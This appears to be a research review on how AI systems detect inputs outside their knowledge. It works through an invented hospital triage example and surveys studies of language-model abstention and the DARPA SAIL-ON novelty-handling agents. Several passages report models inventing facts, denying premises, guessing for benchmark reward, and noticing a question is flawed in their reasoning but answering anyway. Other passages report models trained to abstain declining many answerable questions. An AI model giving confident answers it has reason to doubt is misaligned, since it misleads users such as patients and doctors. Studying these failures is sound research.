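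It seems better to train the component separately and have the surrounding software run it every time. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a robot. The software runs an evaluator each time the robot handles an object, whether or not the main model asks for it, and the main model has no access to the condition the evaluator checks. By the paper's formula, if each of ten steps works 85 percent of the time, the whole task succeeds 20 percent of the time. With up to five attempts at each step and an evaluator that is right 90 percent of the time, this rises to 82 percent. With an evaluator no better than a coin toss, it falls to 14 percent, because the robot repeats steps that had worked and moves on from steps that had not. The gain depends on being able to retry, which is often impossible in a hospital.

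Even a well-designed threshold can go out of date. Sinha and colleagues tested a detector that compares images directly instead of comparing descriptions. It flagged 5 percent of ordinary driving scenes when its stored examples came from the same routes, and 57 percent when they came from other routes, although the streets differed only in appearance and not in danger. Retraining the main network can have a similar effect on any detector that uses its features. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) lists staleness after a change of models among the main failures of routers. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) adds that a router's cutoff needs resetting when the price gap between two models changes, even if their abilities stay the same. A Simplex monitor is less likely to go out of date because it checks the car, not the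 software that drives it. Hobbs and colleagues consider this a major advantage because engineers can replace the main controller without verifying the monitor again.

### A design for the triage program

For the hospital, these findings favour a separate program that runs for every patient after the triage program finishes. The numbers below are invented, like the rest of the example.

**Inputs.** The component receives the patient's temperature, blood values and symptoms, and the probabilities of those symptoms under each of the 40 diseases before the triage program rescales them. It also receives the patient's recent travel and contacts, which the triage program doesn't use, so that the two are less likely to miss the same things. A nurse who feels that something is wrong can raise the alarm by hand.

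One score measures how poorly the best-fitting disease explains the symptoms. Another measures how unusual the patient's travel and contacts are for someone with that disease. The hospital calculates both for 1,000 recent patients with confirmed diagnoses, none of whom were in the training data, and sets the thresholds so that 40 of them would trigger an alarm. Among the next 2,000 patients, about 80 with listed diseases will then trigger false alarms. If the component also catches 6 of the 10 with unlisted diseases, the doctors have about 86 patients to see. They have time for 100, so the other 14 or so places can go to patients for whom the triage program rates two listed diseases about equally likely.

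The 86 referrals cost 5 each, or 430 in total. If the doctors diagnose the six unlisted cases correctly, they avoid six wrong diagnoses and save 600. The component saves more than it costs if it catches at least 5 of the 10 unlisted cases. Li and colleagues measured a catch rate of about a third for the highest-probability score. At that rate, the component would cost more than it saves, unless a missed infection costs more than 100 because it spreads.

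**Response.** A flagged patient waits in a side room with standard infection precautions, and any urgent treatment goes ahead. The doctor examines the patient before looking at the program's diagnosis, so that a figure like 96 percent doesn't sway her. Meanwhile, a general language model suggests unlisted diseases and tests for them. The model can move a patient up the queue but can't cancel an alarm, since even GPT-4 dismissed 11 percent of the real dangers in Sinha and colleagues' test. The alarm stays on until a doctor cancels it. If the component breaks down or lacks data, the screen shows that it is off, because staff might otherwise take the absence of an alarm as an all-clear.

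For every patient, flagged or not, the hospital logs the inputs, both scores, the thresholds, the version of each program, the doctor's decision and the diagnosis that tests eventually confirmed. The confirmed diagnosis is the hardest item to collect, but it is the main way to find misses. Checking a random 20 of the 1,914 patients who raised no alarm would turn up a miss only about 4 percent of the time, because only 4 of them were missed.

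The hospital can also use the log to tell when the thresholds need attention. More than about 115 alarms in 2,000 patients would be unlikely by chance, and could result from an outbreak or just a new brand of thermometer. After any update to the triage program, the hospital rescores recent patients and resets the thresholds before using the new version. It does the same when several flagged patients turn out to have the same new disease and it adds that disease to the list as the 41st entry.

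## Do large language models already handle this without a separate component?

Unlike the triage program, a large language model trained on most of the medical literature has no fixed list of diseases. If the 41st disease is in a tropical medicine textbook, the model may name it, and if the symptoms fit nothing in its training text, it may output "I don't know." A hospital that could rely on both responses would not need a separate component.

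### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument for relying on general training comes from Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which describes a pattern that occurred several times in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a subject into a program, and this helps at first. But as computation gets cheaper, search and learning eventually do better because they are general methods that can use more of it.

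In 1997 a chess program based on massive search beat the world champion, to the dismay of researchers who had spent years programming human ideas about chess. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton thinks the hand-built approach can even slow a field's progress, because it complicates programs in ways that make extra computation harder to use.

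A novelty detector with a hand-chosen distance measure could be the next example. Some evidence fits the pattern, since the same simple score missed far fewer outliers with a large pretrained network than with a small one.

Sutton's argument doesn't rule out separate components, though. He objects to building in what people have discovered about the world, and recommends building in methods of discovery instead. A detector that learns from data contains little human knowledge. AlphaGo, which fits his account of Go well, had separately trained parts.

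General learning methods also need feedback to learn from. Every game of chess ends in a result, but ordinary training text rarely marks where a model's knowledge ends. Sutton's lesson is about which methods perform best in the long run, while a hospital also has to know how often its system misses diseases that aren't on its list this year. That rate is easier to measure for a separate component.

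### A refusal that familiar names switch off

Language models can nevertheless develop something like a detector for what they don't know, without anyone designing it. A base model, which has only learned to continue text, tends to guess. Researchers at Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Haiku continue a sentence about which sport Michael Batkin plays, and it chose pickleball, although it had no information about anyone of that name. When they asked the same model in its usual role as an assistant, it replied that it could not find such a person.

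In 2025 the researchers traced how the model arrived at this reply. They broke its internal activity down into features, which are patterns that each tend to correspond to something recognisable, such as sport or an unfamiliar name. The process seems to work like this:

1. Any question to the assistant activates a group of "can't answer" features, which push the model towards an apology. Refusal is therefore the default.
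2. An unfamiliar name activates further features that strengthen the refusal.
3. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "basketball".

When the researchers artificially activated the "known entity" features during the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

The circuit can misfire because it responds to how familiar the name is, even when the question is about something else. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. His name had activated some of the "known entity" features, which weakened the refusal. The model apparently could not retrieve any of his papers, but it still gave a plausible title from the right field and did not mark it as a guess. When the researchers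 suppressed the "known entity" features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found similar features in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. For each feature they then calculated

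(share of known entities that activate it) − (share of unknown entities that activate it).

A score near 1 marks a feature for known entities, and a score near −1 marks one for unknown entities. The best features worked for all four kinds of entity.

Changing these features also changed the answers. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smallest model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and even a question about where LeBron James was born. Strengthening the "known" feature made it invent a birth date for Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in two larger models.

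Ferrando and colleagues found the features for recognising familiar names in the base model, before its training as an assistant, so this ability had emerged by itself. Google then trained the assistant on examples of refusals, which seems to have connected the ability to declining. This is evidence for emergence, but only for half of the mechanism, since developers deliberately trained the response.

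Familiarity is also an imperfect guide to knowledge. A forum post titled *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* reports that the model confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when asked in Arabic. Because the tower is familiar, a circuit of this kind would not block the wrong answer. A patient with the 41st disease may have a fever, a rash and a headache, which are also familiar, so there would be no unfamiliar name to keep the refusal active.

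### Questions without an answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) was the largest early test of whether models decline to answer when they should. It combined 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions and tested 20 models on them. A smaller language model judged whether each response was an abstention, which could mean admitting ignorance, asking for clarification or pointing out a false assumption. The judge matched human labels on 88 percent of a sample.

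Abstention ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. Larger models were hardly better than small ones. Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models, which are trained to write out a long chain of steps before answering, with their ordinary versions. The reasoning training made abstention worse by 24 percent on average, and worse even in mathematics and science, which the training had covered. Giving one model more room to reason improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but then gave a definite answer.

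The likely cause is that developers reward only correct answers when they train reasoning, using problems with answers that a computer can check. In a family of open models with published versions from each stage of training, abstention generally improved after training on example answers and human preferences, then got worse after training on checkable problems.

Unanswerable questions are not all out-of-model inputs, however. The benchmark has six kinds, and the last column below applies the distinction to each.

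| Kind of question | Why the model should not give a definite answer | Is it out-of-model? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody has an agreed answer. | Perhaps, and for everyone |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue. | Usually not, since the model may have the correct fact |
| Stale | The answer has changed since training. | Often |
| Subjective | The answer depends on personal views. | Usually not, since the model can describe the views |
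| Underspecified context | The question lacks a necessary detail. | No |
| Underspecified intent | It is unclear what the person wants. | No |

For example, a dog owner might have a prescription for 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram and ask how much to give. The model can't answer without the dog's weight, but its knowledge covers dogs of every weight, so it only has to ask for the weight. Conversely, a question can have a good answer even when the input is out-of-model. One such question is whether a patient with an unknown infection should go into a side room.

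Later studies of tasks with missing details suggest that reasoning models often detect the problem but continue anyway. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found that reasoning models abstained less reliably than people. The models needed at most about a quarter of their written reasoning to identify what was missing, and the rest may have been redundant. People spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones.

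In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) interrupted five reasoning models as they worked on flawed mathematics problems. Some models had made up missing numbers. Others had kept reasoning without reaching an answer until they hit the length limit, and in more than half of these cases the model could have abstained correctly if asked for its answer earlier. A simple classifier using the models' internal activity could distinguish answerable from unanswerable problems, with accuracy above 80 percent for most models by the end of their reasoning. So the models had information about which problems were unanswerable but did not act on it.

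### Horse armour from the future

In *DECLINECRAFT*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tested something much closer to the 41st disease. They wrote 300 questions about items and features that appeared in the documentation of the video game Minecraft only after March 2025, and 700 questions that older documentation could answer. One question asks how much protection copper horse armour gives. A model trained before the armour existed would have no way to find the number, even if it knew everything about horses, arrows and iron armour.

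Models failed either by inventing a number or by denying the premise. One replied that copper horse armour was not a recognised item and therefore gave no protection. Denying the premise is another form of the triage program's mistake, even though it can look like caution, because the model treats its own list of items as complete. Thakur and colleagues counted an abstention as correct only if the model acknowledged that it lacked the information.

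Across 27 models, some tested both with and without extended reasoning, the models correctly abstained an average of only 17.1 percent of the time. The rate rose to 56.4 percent when they could also see five passages from the old documentation. The passages did not contain the answers, but a passage that listed leather, iron, gold and diamond armour made it easier to notice that copper was missing. Letting the models ask for more passages lowered the rate to 46.4 percent and barely improved their accuracy on answerable questions. One model that had correctly abstained then found a passage about a different creature and based its answer on it.

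Neither larger nor newer models abstained more reliably. Without the passages, extended reasoning significantly reduced correct abstention in 8 of the 13 models where it could be switched on and off, and mostly turned admissions of ignorance into premise denials. This result depends on the strict scoring, which doesn't count premise denials as abstentions. The instructions didn't mention that the game might contain newer items, and saying so might prevent many of the denials. Most of the models were open, and cost limited the choice, so the strongest models might do better.

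### How current models score

The models in AbstentionBench, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now several generations old. *AA-Omniscience*, a test of difficult factual questions run by the company Artificial Analysis, is a better guide to current models. Its main score is roughly the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer does not lower it. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above 0. On the newer leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

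That is a big improvement, but a model can raise its score either by answering more questions correctly or by declining more often. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68 percent. Its score of 46 implies that it answered about 22 percent of questions wrongly and declined or only partly answered about 10 percent. So when it did not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about two times in three.

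Gemini 4 Carbon is not among the three highest accuracy results, the lowest of which is 66 percent, so it answered at most 66 percent of the questions correctly. It answered about 12 percent wrongly and therefore declined at least about 22 percent. It beats a model with more correct answers because it guesses less. Answering more questions correctly and declining those it would get wrong are evidently still separate abilities in even the best model.

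Web search helps, but earlier models still made many errors with it. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes a test of conversations about law, research, medicine and programming. Claude Opus 4.5, which newer Claude models have replaced, gave false information in about 60 percent of cases without web search and 30 percent with it. In the research questions, search cut the rate of wrong or non-existent references from 38.6 to 7 percent. The rate of claims that the reference did not support fell proportionally less, from 83.9 to 29.5 percent.

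### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace such errors to both stages of training. In the first stage, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Some facts in that text, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern. A model can learn Einstein's birthday because it appears many times, but it can't work out a birthday that never appears.

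By the Good–Turing estimate, if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, then about 20 percent of the birthdays in further text of the same kind would be new to the model. A model that imitates the text well will state birthdays for these people as well, and nearly all of them will be wrong, because each person has 364 wrong birthdays and only one right one. The theorem behind this says that, with a probability of at least 99 percent,

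error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here *s* is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, *E* is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, and *N* is the number of training examples. With 100 million examples about birthdays, the two middle terms come to about 2 percentage points, so if *s* is 20 percent, the error rate is at least 18 percent minus δ.

The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. It compares how much probability the model gives to its more likely answers with how often those answers occur in the training text. Training normally makes δ small, because a model with a large δ could match the text better just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

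*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, proved an earlier version that did not include questions or the option of answering "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of that bound becomes uninformative once the training text is large enough relative to the number of possible unseen statements, although a further assumption removes this dependence.

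The floor applies to base models that imitate text, and a model that can decline to answer can avoid it. As Kalai and colleagues note, a program with a list of stored answers and a calculator could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never make an error. So the theorem doesn't show that false answers are inevitable. A separate component trained on the same text couldn't find the missing birthdays, but it might well detect that a person is obscure.

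Developers try to teach models to decline in the second stage of training, but most tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, then a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than declining earns. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations* describes another test in which OpenAI's o4-mini looked more accurate than a small GPT-5 model but gave wrong answers 75 percent of the time. The GPT-5 model declined more often and made fewer mistakes.

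Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target *t* in each question and deducting

t / (1 − t)

points for a wrong answer. A model with a probability *p* of being right then expects p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points from answering, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. This is Chow's rule in the form of exam instructions. A target of 90 percent means a deduction of 9 points, and the hospital's 95 percent threshold would mean 19. The test by Artificial Analysis deducts 1 point, which corresponds to a target of 50 percent. A model that does well on it may therefore still guess far too readily for a hospital.

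### Training a model to decline

In an early remedy from 2024, Roi Cohen and colleagues added an "I don't know" symbol to the vocabulary of existing language models and trained them further. Whenever a model predicted the wrong next word, the training moved some of the probability from that word to the new symbol. The models then expressed uncertainty more often but lost a small amount of knowledge. Vempala told IBM that penalising "I don't know" less than a wrong word in the first stage of training might have other undesirable effects.

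A more direct method is to use reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 point for a success, *c* points for a safe fallback and 0 for an error, where *c* is between 0 and 1. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that this often goes wrong. They trained a small network to solve mazes, with a safe square near the start as the fallback. When the safe square was worth 0.3 points or more, the network soon went there every time instead of trying to solve the maze. When it was worth 0.1, the network stopped using the safe square.

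The cause resembles the one that keeps neglected experts from recovering in a mixture-of-experts network. Once the network falls back nearly every time, it rarely attempts the maze, so it gets almost no training signal from success. Arora and colleagues therefore maximise a different quantity,

(1 − c) × log(chance of success) + c × log(1 − chance of error).

The slope of a logarithm gets steeper as its argument approaches zero, which makes up for the rarity of successes. Suppose *c* is 0.8 and the model solves a kind of problem in 20 percent of its attempts. The model does best never to attempt such a problem under the simple reward, but to attempt it a quarter of the time under the new formula, so it keeps getting chances to improve. If it could solve the problem in more than 80 percent of attempts, it would do best always to try under either method.

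They trained a small language model this way on mathematics problems, with instructions ranging from always attempting an answer to being careful and not guessing. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the most cautious instruction cut the error rate from 79.1 to 8.9 percent while lowering the success rate by only 3.1 percentage points. It follows that, with that instruction, the model declined at least 73 percent of the problems and got at least a third of its answers wrong.

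Some of this caution carried over to other subjects. One score on AbstentionBench combines how many unanswerable questions the model declined with how often it was right to decline. That score rose from 0.472 with a fairly bold instruction to 0.677 with the most cautious one, compared with 0.590 for a standard model of the same size. In Minesweeper, where one wrong move ends the game, rewarding safe play cut errors from 17 to 6 percent and even raised the success rate from 67.4 to 77.4 percent. Arora and colleagues have not tested the method on programs that write software or carry out long tasks.

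The results in Minecraft are less encouraging. Thakur and colleagues tested three small models that other researchers had trained to abstain, using earlier methods. Training raised one model's rate of correct abstention from 35.7 to 89.3 percent, but the model then attempted only 43.6 percent of the questions it could have answered from the documentation. The training had much the same effect as lowering a detector's threshold. None of the three models clearly improved on ordinary models' best trade-off between abstaining correctly and attempting answerable questions.

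Such a trade-off would be hard to accept where out-of-model inputs are rare. If the hospital's program declined at these rates, it would refer about 9 of the 10 patients with unlisted diseases and about 1,120 of the 1,990 others. Less than 1 percent of its referrals would be for unlisted diseases, and the doctors have time for only 100 patients. The method of Arora and colleagues might give a better trade-off, but nobody has reported trying it on the Minecraft questions.

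### Better training or a separate part?

The models that recognised a flawed question and answered it anyway could improve in either way. Tsvilodub and colleagues changed the training to penalise reasoning that continued after the model had worked out whether anything was missing. Correct abstention improved by 14.7 percent on average, and the written reasoning became 44 percent shorter.

Liu and colleagues added a monitor without changing the model itself. The monitor reads the model's internal activity as it reasons, and if the question looks unanswerable, the system encourages the model to abstain. For one model, this raised abstention on flawed mathematics problems from 16.9 to 60.9 percent, while accuracy on sound problems fell only from 62.0 to 60.9 percent. For a stronger model, abstention rose from 54.2 to 78.2 percent, and accuracy on sound problems fell by 1.5 points.

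The monitor could be worthwhile here, although even a small loss on ordinary inputs matters when most inputs are ordinary. If the first model's rates held in the hospital, the monitor would catch about 4 more of the 10 unlisted diseases and give up about 21 correct diagnoses among the other patients. If each of those 21 patients saw a doctor instead, the referrals would cost 105, and the avoided misdiagnoses would save about 420. However, the rates come from mathematics problems with missing numbers, and the monitor had examples of such problems to learn from, so the rates may not hold for new diseases.

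The evidence therefore favours both better training and a separate component. Models often have the information they need to decline, and training can make them use it, especially if tests stop rewarding guesses. Where that information is missing, more training on the same text can't supply it. In the one test here built around information newer than the models' knowledge, adding an outside source helped most, even when the source was outdated. In the hospital, the patient's travel and contacts already serve as an outside source, and the language model could also flag cases it rates as unusual.

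## How have such components coped with surprises their builders did not choose?

If the hospital's engineers tested their own component, they might unintentionally choose surprises it handles well. Researchers have the same problem, because they often choose the tests for the detectors they build. The largest attempt to avoid this was SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), a programme that the US military research agency DARPA announced in February 2019.

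### Hidden changes to familiar games

Ted Senator, who managed the SAIL-ON programme, used chess to explain its purpose. In DARPA's *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019), he asks what a chess program would do if the board grew in the middle of a game, if rooks began to move like bishops, or if the goal became capturing all the opponent's pawns. The program would have to recognise that the world had changed, characterise the change, adapt its response and update its model. Researchers call the last two steps novelty accommodation. The steps did not include handing the game over to a person, so SAIL-ON tested whether systems could cope on their own.

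DARPA's 2019 call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)*, defines novelty as a situation that violates stated or unstated assumptions about agents, the environment or their interactions. It criticises research in which the same people create the novelty and develop the solution. DARPA therefore paid some teams to build agents and others to write software that generated novelties. DARPA preferred unpredictable generators to ones that picked from a long prepared list.

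*Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) reports that the programme ran until 2023, with ten agent teams, six evaluation teams and a firewall between the two groups. The test domains included Monopoly, Minecraft, Angry Birds, balancing a pole on a cart, and image recognition. By the end, every agent had to handle eight types of novelty in three domains and a military one.

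| Type of novelty | What is new | Example in chess |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things that do not act by themselves | The board has more columns. |
| Agents | Things that do act by themselves | The opponent uses a new opening strategy. |
| Actions | How other agents behave | The opponent takes longer over each move. |
| Relations | Fixed relationships between things | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions. |
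| Interactions | How things affect one another | Capturing a piece also costs the player a piece. |
| Environment | Conditions that do not depend on any particular thing | All pieces move forward one square every three turns. |
| Goals | What other agents are trying to achieve | A player wins by capturing one piece of each type. |
| Events | Changes that no agent's action directly causes | Captured pieces return after a delay. |

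In each trial, an agent first played ordinary games. At some point the evaluators introduced a novelty without telling the agent, and usually kept it in place until the end. A detection counted only if the agent had raised no false alarm beforehand. To measure accommodation, the evaluators compared the agent with a good baseline agent that had no means of handling novelty. One measure was

(agent's performance after the change) / (baseline's performance before the change),

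and another was

(agent's performance after) / (agent's performance after + baseline's performance after).

Suppose the baseline wins 60 percent of games before the change and 20 percent after it, while the agent wins 45 percent after it. The first measure is 0.75, so the agent has not fully made up for the change. The second is 0.69, and 0.5 would mean that the agent did no better than the baseline.

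### A Monopoly player that keeps checking the rent

Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, describe an agent for Monopoly, a board game in which players buy properties and try to bankrupt each other by charging rent. They did not know which novelties it would face, so they decided against training a large neural network on the standard game. Their agent works like this:

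1. It keeps a record of what it expects, such as the rent on each property and the probability of each dice roll.
2. It compares the record with what happens. It can read some values directly from the state of the game, but learns others only by acting, for example by selling a property. It updates the dice probabilities after each roll.
3. If a value has changed, it reports a novelty and puts the new value into the formula it uses to judge positions.
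4. It works out the position that each possible move would lead to, rules out moves that risk bankruptcy, and chooses the move with the best resulting position.

The formula adds up the agent's assets, the rent it expects to gain or lose, and the value of completing a set of same-coloured properties. It halves the set's value for each property still missing. A set that could earn 800 counts as 400 if one property is missing and 200 if two are. The size of the set is a variable, so the formula still works if a novelty makes the sets larger.

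An independent team tested the agent in trials of 100 games against three standard opponents. The novelties were new classes of property or action, changed attributes (such as rents and mortgage rates), and changed representations (such as properties in different positions or colour sets). The table compares the agent with the best competing team.

| Novelty | Detected: agent | Detected: best competitor | Games won: agent | Games won: best competitor |
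|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 76% | 64% |
| New class, easy | 40% | 20% | 71% | 58% |
| New class, medium | 47% | 20% | 65% | 62% |
| New class, hard | 48% | 24% | 29% | 43% |
| Attribute, easy | 90% | 80% | 70% | 62% |
| Attribute, medium | 90% | 90% | 94% | 69% |
| Attribute, hard | 75% | 20% | 62% | 46% |
| Representation, easy | 52% | 3% | 75% | 58% |
| Representation, medium | 32% | 13% | 78% | 51% |
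| Representation, hard | 32% | 20% | 82% | 68% |

The agent won more games than its best competitor in every condition except hard new classes, but a higher detection rate did not always come with more wins. It detected only 32 percent of the hard changes in representation, yet it won 82 percent of those games, more than it won with no novelty. It detected 48 percent of the hard new classes and won 29 percent of those games, compared with the 25 percent that each of four equally good players would win.

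A likely reason is that the formula uses the current layout of the board, so the agent can play well on a rearranged board without detecting that anything has moved. The formula may not account for a new class of property or action, in which case detecting it does not help the agent decide what to do. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues could not check this because the evaluators kept the novelties secret even after the test.

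### Working out a changed rule

A team with some of the same members later built a second Monopoly agent that can also work out which rule has changed. *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (Thai, Shen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a player who has 500 and pays the fine to leave jail. The agent's rules put the fine at 50, so it predicts that the player will have 450 left, but it observes 477. It then removes the rule that the fine is 50, lets the fine be any whole number from 1 to 500, and rejects every value that fails to predict 477, which leaves only 23. The agent writes the new fine into its rules and replans by using them to simulate a few moves ahead.

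An outside team tested the agent on more than 60 hidden novelties, in at least 600 tournaments of 100 games each. Thai and colleagues replaced the logic program with faster Python code for these tests. The agent detected every novelty that involved actions or interactions and raised no false alarms, but it missed 20 percent of the hard novelties that involved relations.

Some changes of this kind show only after a particular move. For example, a new rule might require a player to build on all the properties of a colour at once, but apply only to the green ones. Green properties are expensive, and an agent that never completes the set will never encounter the rule. Deliberate exploration, like the "explore" action in the work of Halpern and colleagues, could reveal it. The misses seem to have done little harm in this test, since the agent still won about 94 percent of its games with the hard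 relation novelties. A rule that a player never encounters often makes no difference to her. A hospital can't rely on that, because a dangerous combination of two drugs may stay hidden until a patient needs both.

Thai and colleagues also compared the agent with a copy that lacked the part for handling novelty. The two agents otherwise plan in the same way, so the comparison comes close to testing an explicit component directly.

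| Novelty involves | Games won with the component | Games won without it |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 83% | 76% |
| Relations | 82% | 68% |
| Interactions | 90% | 73% |

The component helped with all three types of surprise, by 7 to 17 percentage points. But the team ran this comparison itself, and the results varied considerably between tournaments. The agent also won more than two-thirds of its games without the component, presumably because changing one rule leaves most of Monopoly the same.

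### Repairing a model of physics

*A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to physical domains, where events such as a bird's flight or a tower's collapse are harder to describe exactly than rules about money. The paper's architecture, HYDRA, gives an agent a written model of how its world works, covering gravity and collisions, for instance, and the agent uses this model to plan. One monitor checks for objects of unknown type, a second for outcomes that differ from the plan, and a third for rewards that differ from a neural network's predictions.

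The monitor for outcomes computes an inconsistency score over the *T* steps of a plan:

C = (1/T) × Σ γⁱ × (distance between observed and predicted states at step i).

Small errors accumulate as a plan runs, so the constant γ, which lies between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. The designers set the alarm threshold by hand for each domain. For the pole and cart, where the model is nearly exact, it is 0.009. In Angry Birds, where players launch birds at pigs sheltering in towers of blocks, the designers use a different score. This score is the error in the bird's predicted maximum height plus 50 for each pig whose survival the agent predicted wrongly, and the threshold is 10. The agent responds to an unknown object by shooting a bird at it to learn about it, which is safe in a game, though similar experiments on a medical patient could cause harm.

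When the agent decides that the world has changed, it searches for a repair to its model. It tries small changes, such as slightly stronger gravity, and recalculates what the plan should have led to under each one. It keeps adding changes until the predictions are close enough to what it observed. For example, if gravity in the game rose from 10 to 13 and the search could change it in steps of 1, three steps would make the predictions match the observations again.

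The search could also settle on a wrong explanation that works just as well for aiming. For a given launch angle, the path of a thrown object depends only on gravity divided by the square of its launch speed. An agent that left gravity at 10 and reduced the bird's launch speed by 12 percent would therefore predict the same path and aim correctly, but its predictions would fail for a block that simply falls.

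Chao, Piotrowski and colleagues, in *Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World*, moved HYDRA to military simulators, where an aircraft has to destroy a radar station defended by missiles. The simulators' standard planners failed completely when a novelty appeared, so an adaptive agent had plenty of room to do better. In these simulators, HYDRA's repairs could only change the values of variables already in its model, in steps fixed beforehand.

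Mohan and colleagues also assume that each trial contains at most one novelty, which arrives between episodes and stays. They argue that two changes at once are very unlikely if changes happen independently. But real changes often happen together. An epidemic can bring a hospital a new disease, a shortage of tests and a different mix of patients in the same week.

### What the programme concluded

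Holder, Senator and colleagues report that an agent's performance after a change did not depend directly on how accurately it detected the change. Some agents did well because their methods never relied on the details that had changed. Characterising a novelty also did not significantly improve an agent's ability to adapt to it. Both findings fit the Monopoly results, and the example of the wrong gravity suggests one reason why characterisation did not help more.

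For an agent that has to keep playing whatever happens, a main system that relies on few assumptions may be more useful than an accurate detector. Detection matters more in settings where an alarm can bring in someone who knows more, such as a hospital, but SAIL-ON did not test such settings.

In *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023), people still coped far better with novelty than the 11 agents tested. The study applied eight novelties to five physical situations in Angry Birds, such as rolling, falling and sliding, and each task could be solved only by dealing with the novelty. Some agents that were good at the ordinary tasks did much worse on the altered ones, and the agents that adapted typically took longer than people.

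Holder and colleagues add that nobody has found a clear way to tell in advance how difficult a novelty will be. Moving to a new setting can change the difficulty even when the task stays the same. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2023) describes planning software for an underwater robot. In its simulator, any change in the sensor readings meant that something had really changed, so the developers had little reason to expect false alarms. In the open sea the readings varied all the time, so the software would keep reporting discrepancies and making new plans, which could leave the robot frozen or drifting. The software worked at sea only after its developers grouped similar readings together.

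### Language models in altered surroundings

The SAIL-ON agents relied heavily on models and rules that their designers had written for each game. Language models now do many tasks without such preparation, and Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, tested how they cope when their surroundings change. The models worked as agents that type commands into a computer. An automated system called AGNI took a task that an agent had completed, looked for an assumption behind its success, and broke that assumption. For example, if the agent had saved its results in a certain folder, AGNI might make that folder read-only. The agent's instructions stayed the same and did not mention the change.

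When the tasks were altered, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84 to 53 percent on the easiest of three sets, and from 64 to 38 percent and from 56 to 40 percent on the other two. Success on the ordinary tasks was a poor predictor of success on the altered ones. GPT-5.4-mini did slightly better than Kimi-2.6 on the easiest ordinary tasks, with 95 percent against 93, but worse on the altered versions, with 62 percent against 75.

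The models often detected that something was wrong but failed to identify what it was. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each detected the change in about 80 percent of attempts, but Grok revised its strategy in only 47 percent, compared with 78 percent for GPT-5.5. When Singh and colleagues gave the models instructions that described the exact change, the models recovered an average of 72 percent of the lost performance.

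That seems to contradict SAIL-ON's finding that characterising a novelty helps little. The results may differ because the agents work differently. The first Monopoly agent reads the current rents each time it moves, so it adjusts to a new rent without needing to know why it changed. An agent that cannot save a file has to find out why before it can choose between unlocking the folder and using another one.

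Training helped when it included surprises. Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in several ways and tested it on tasks it had not been trained on.

| Training | Success on ordinary tasks | Success on altered tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 36% | 7% |
| Ordinary tasks only | 57% | 11% |
| Half ordinary tasks, half altered versions | 60% | 29% |
| The same, with a label for the purpose of each step | 64% | 38% |

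In the last row, the model had to label each step as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. This small piece of explicit structure inside a general model added to the gains from practice. Rewarding particular patterns of labels added almost nothing, and one such reward cut success on the altered tasks to 25 percent. The gains from practice were much smaller in absolute terms on a second, harder set of tasks, where success on altered versions rose from 2.7 to 5 percent.

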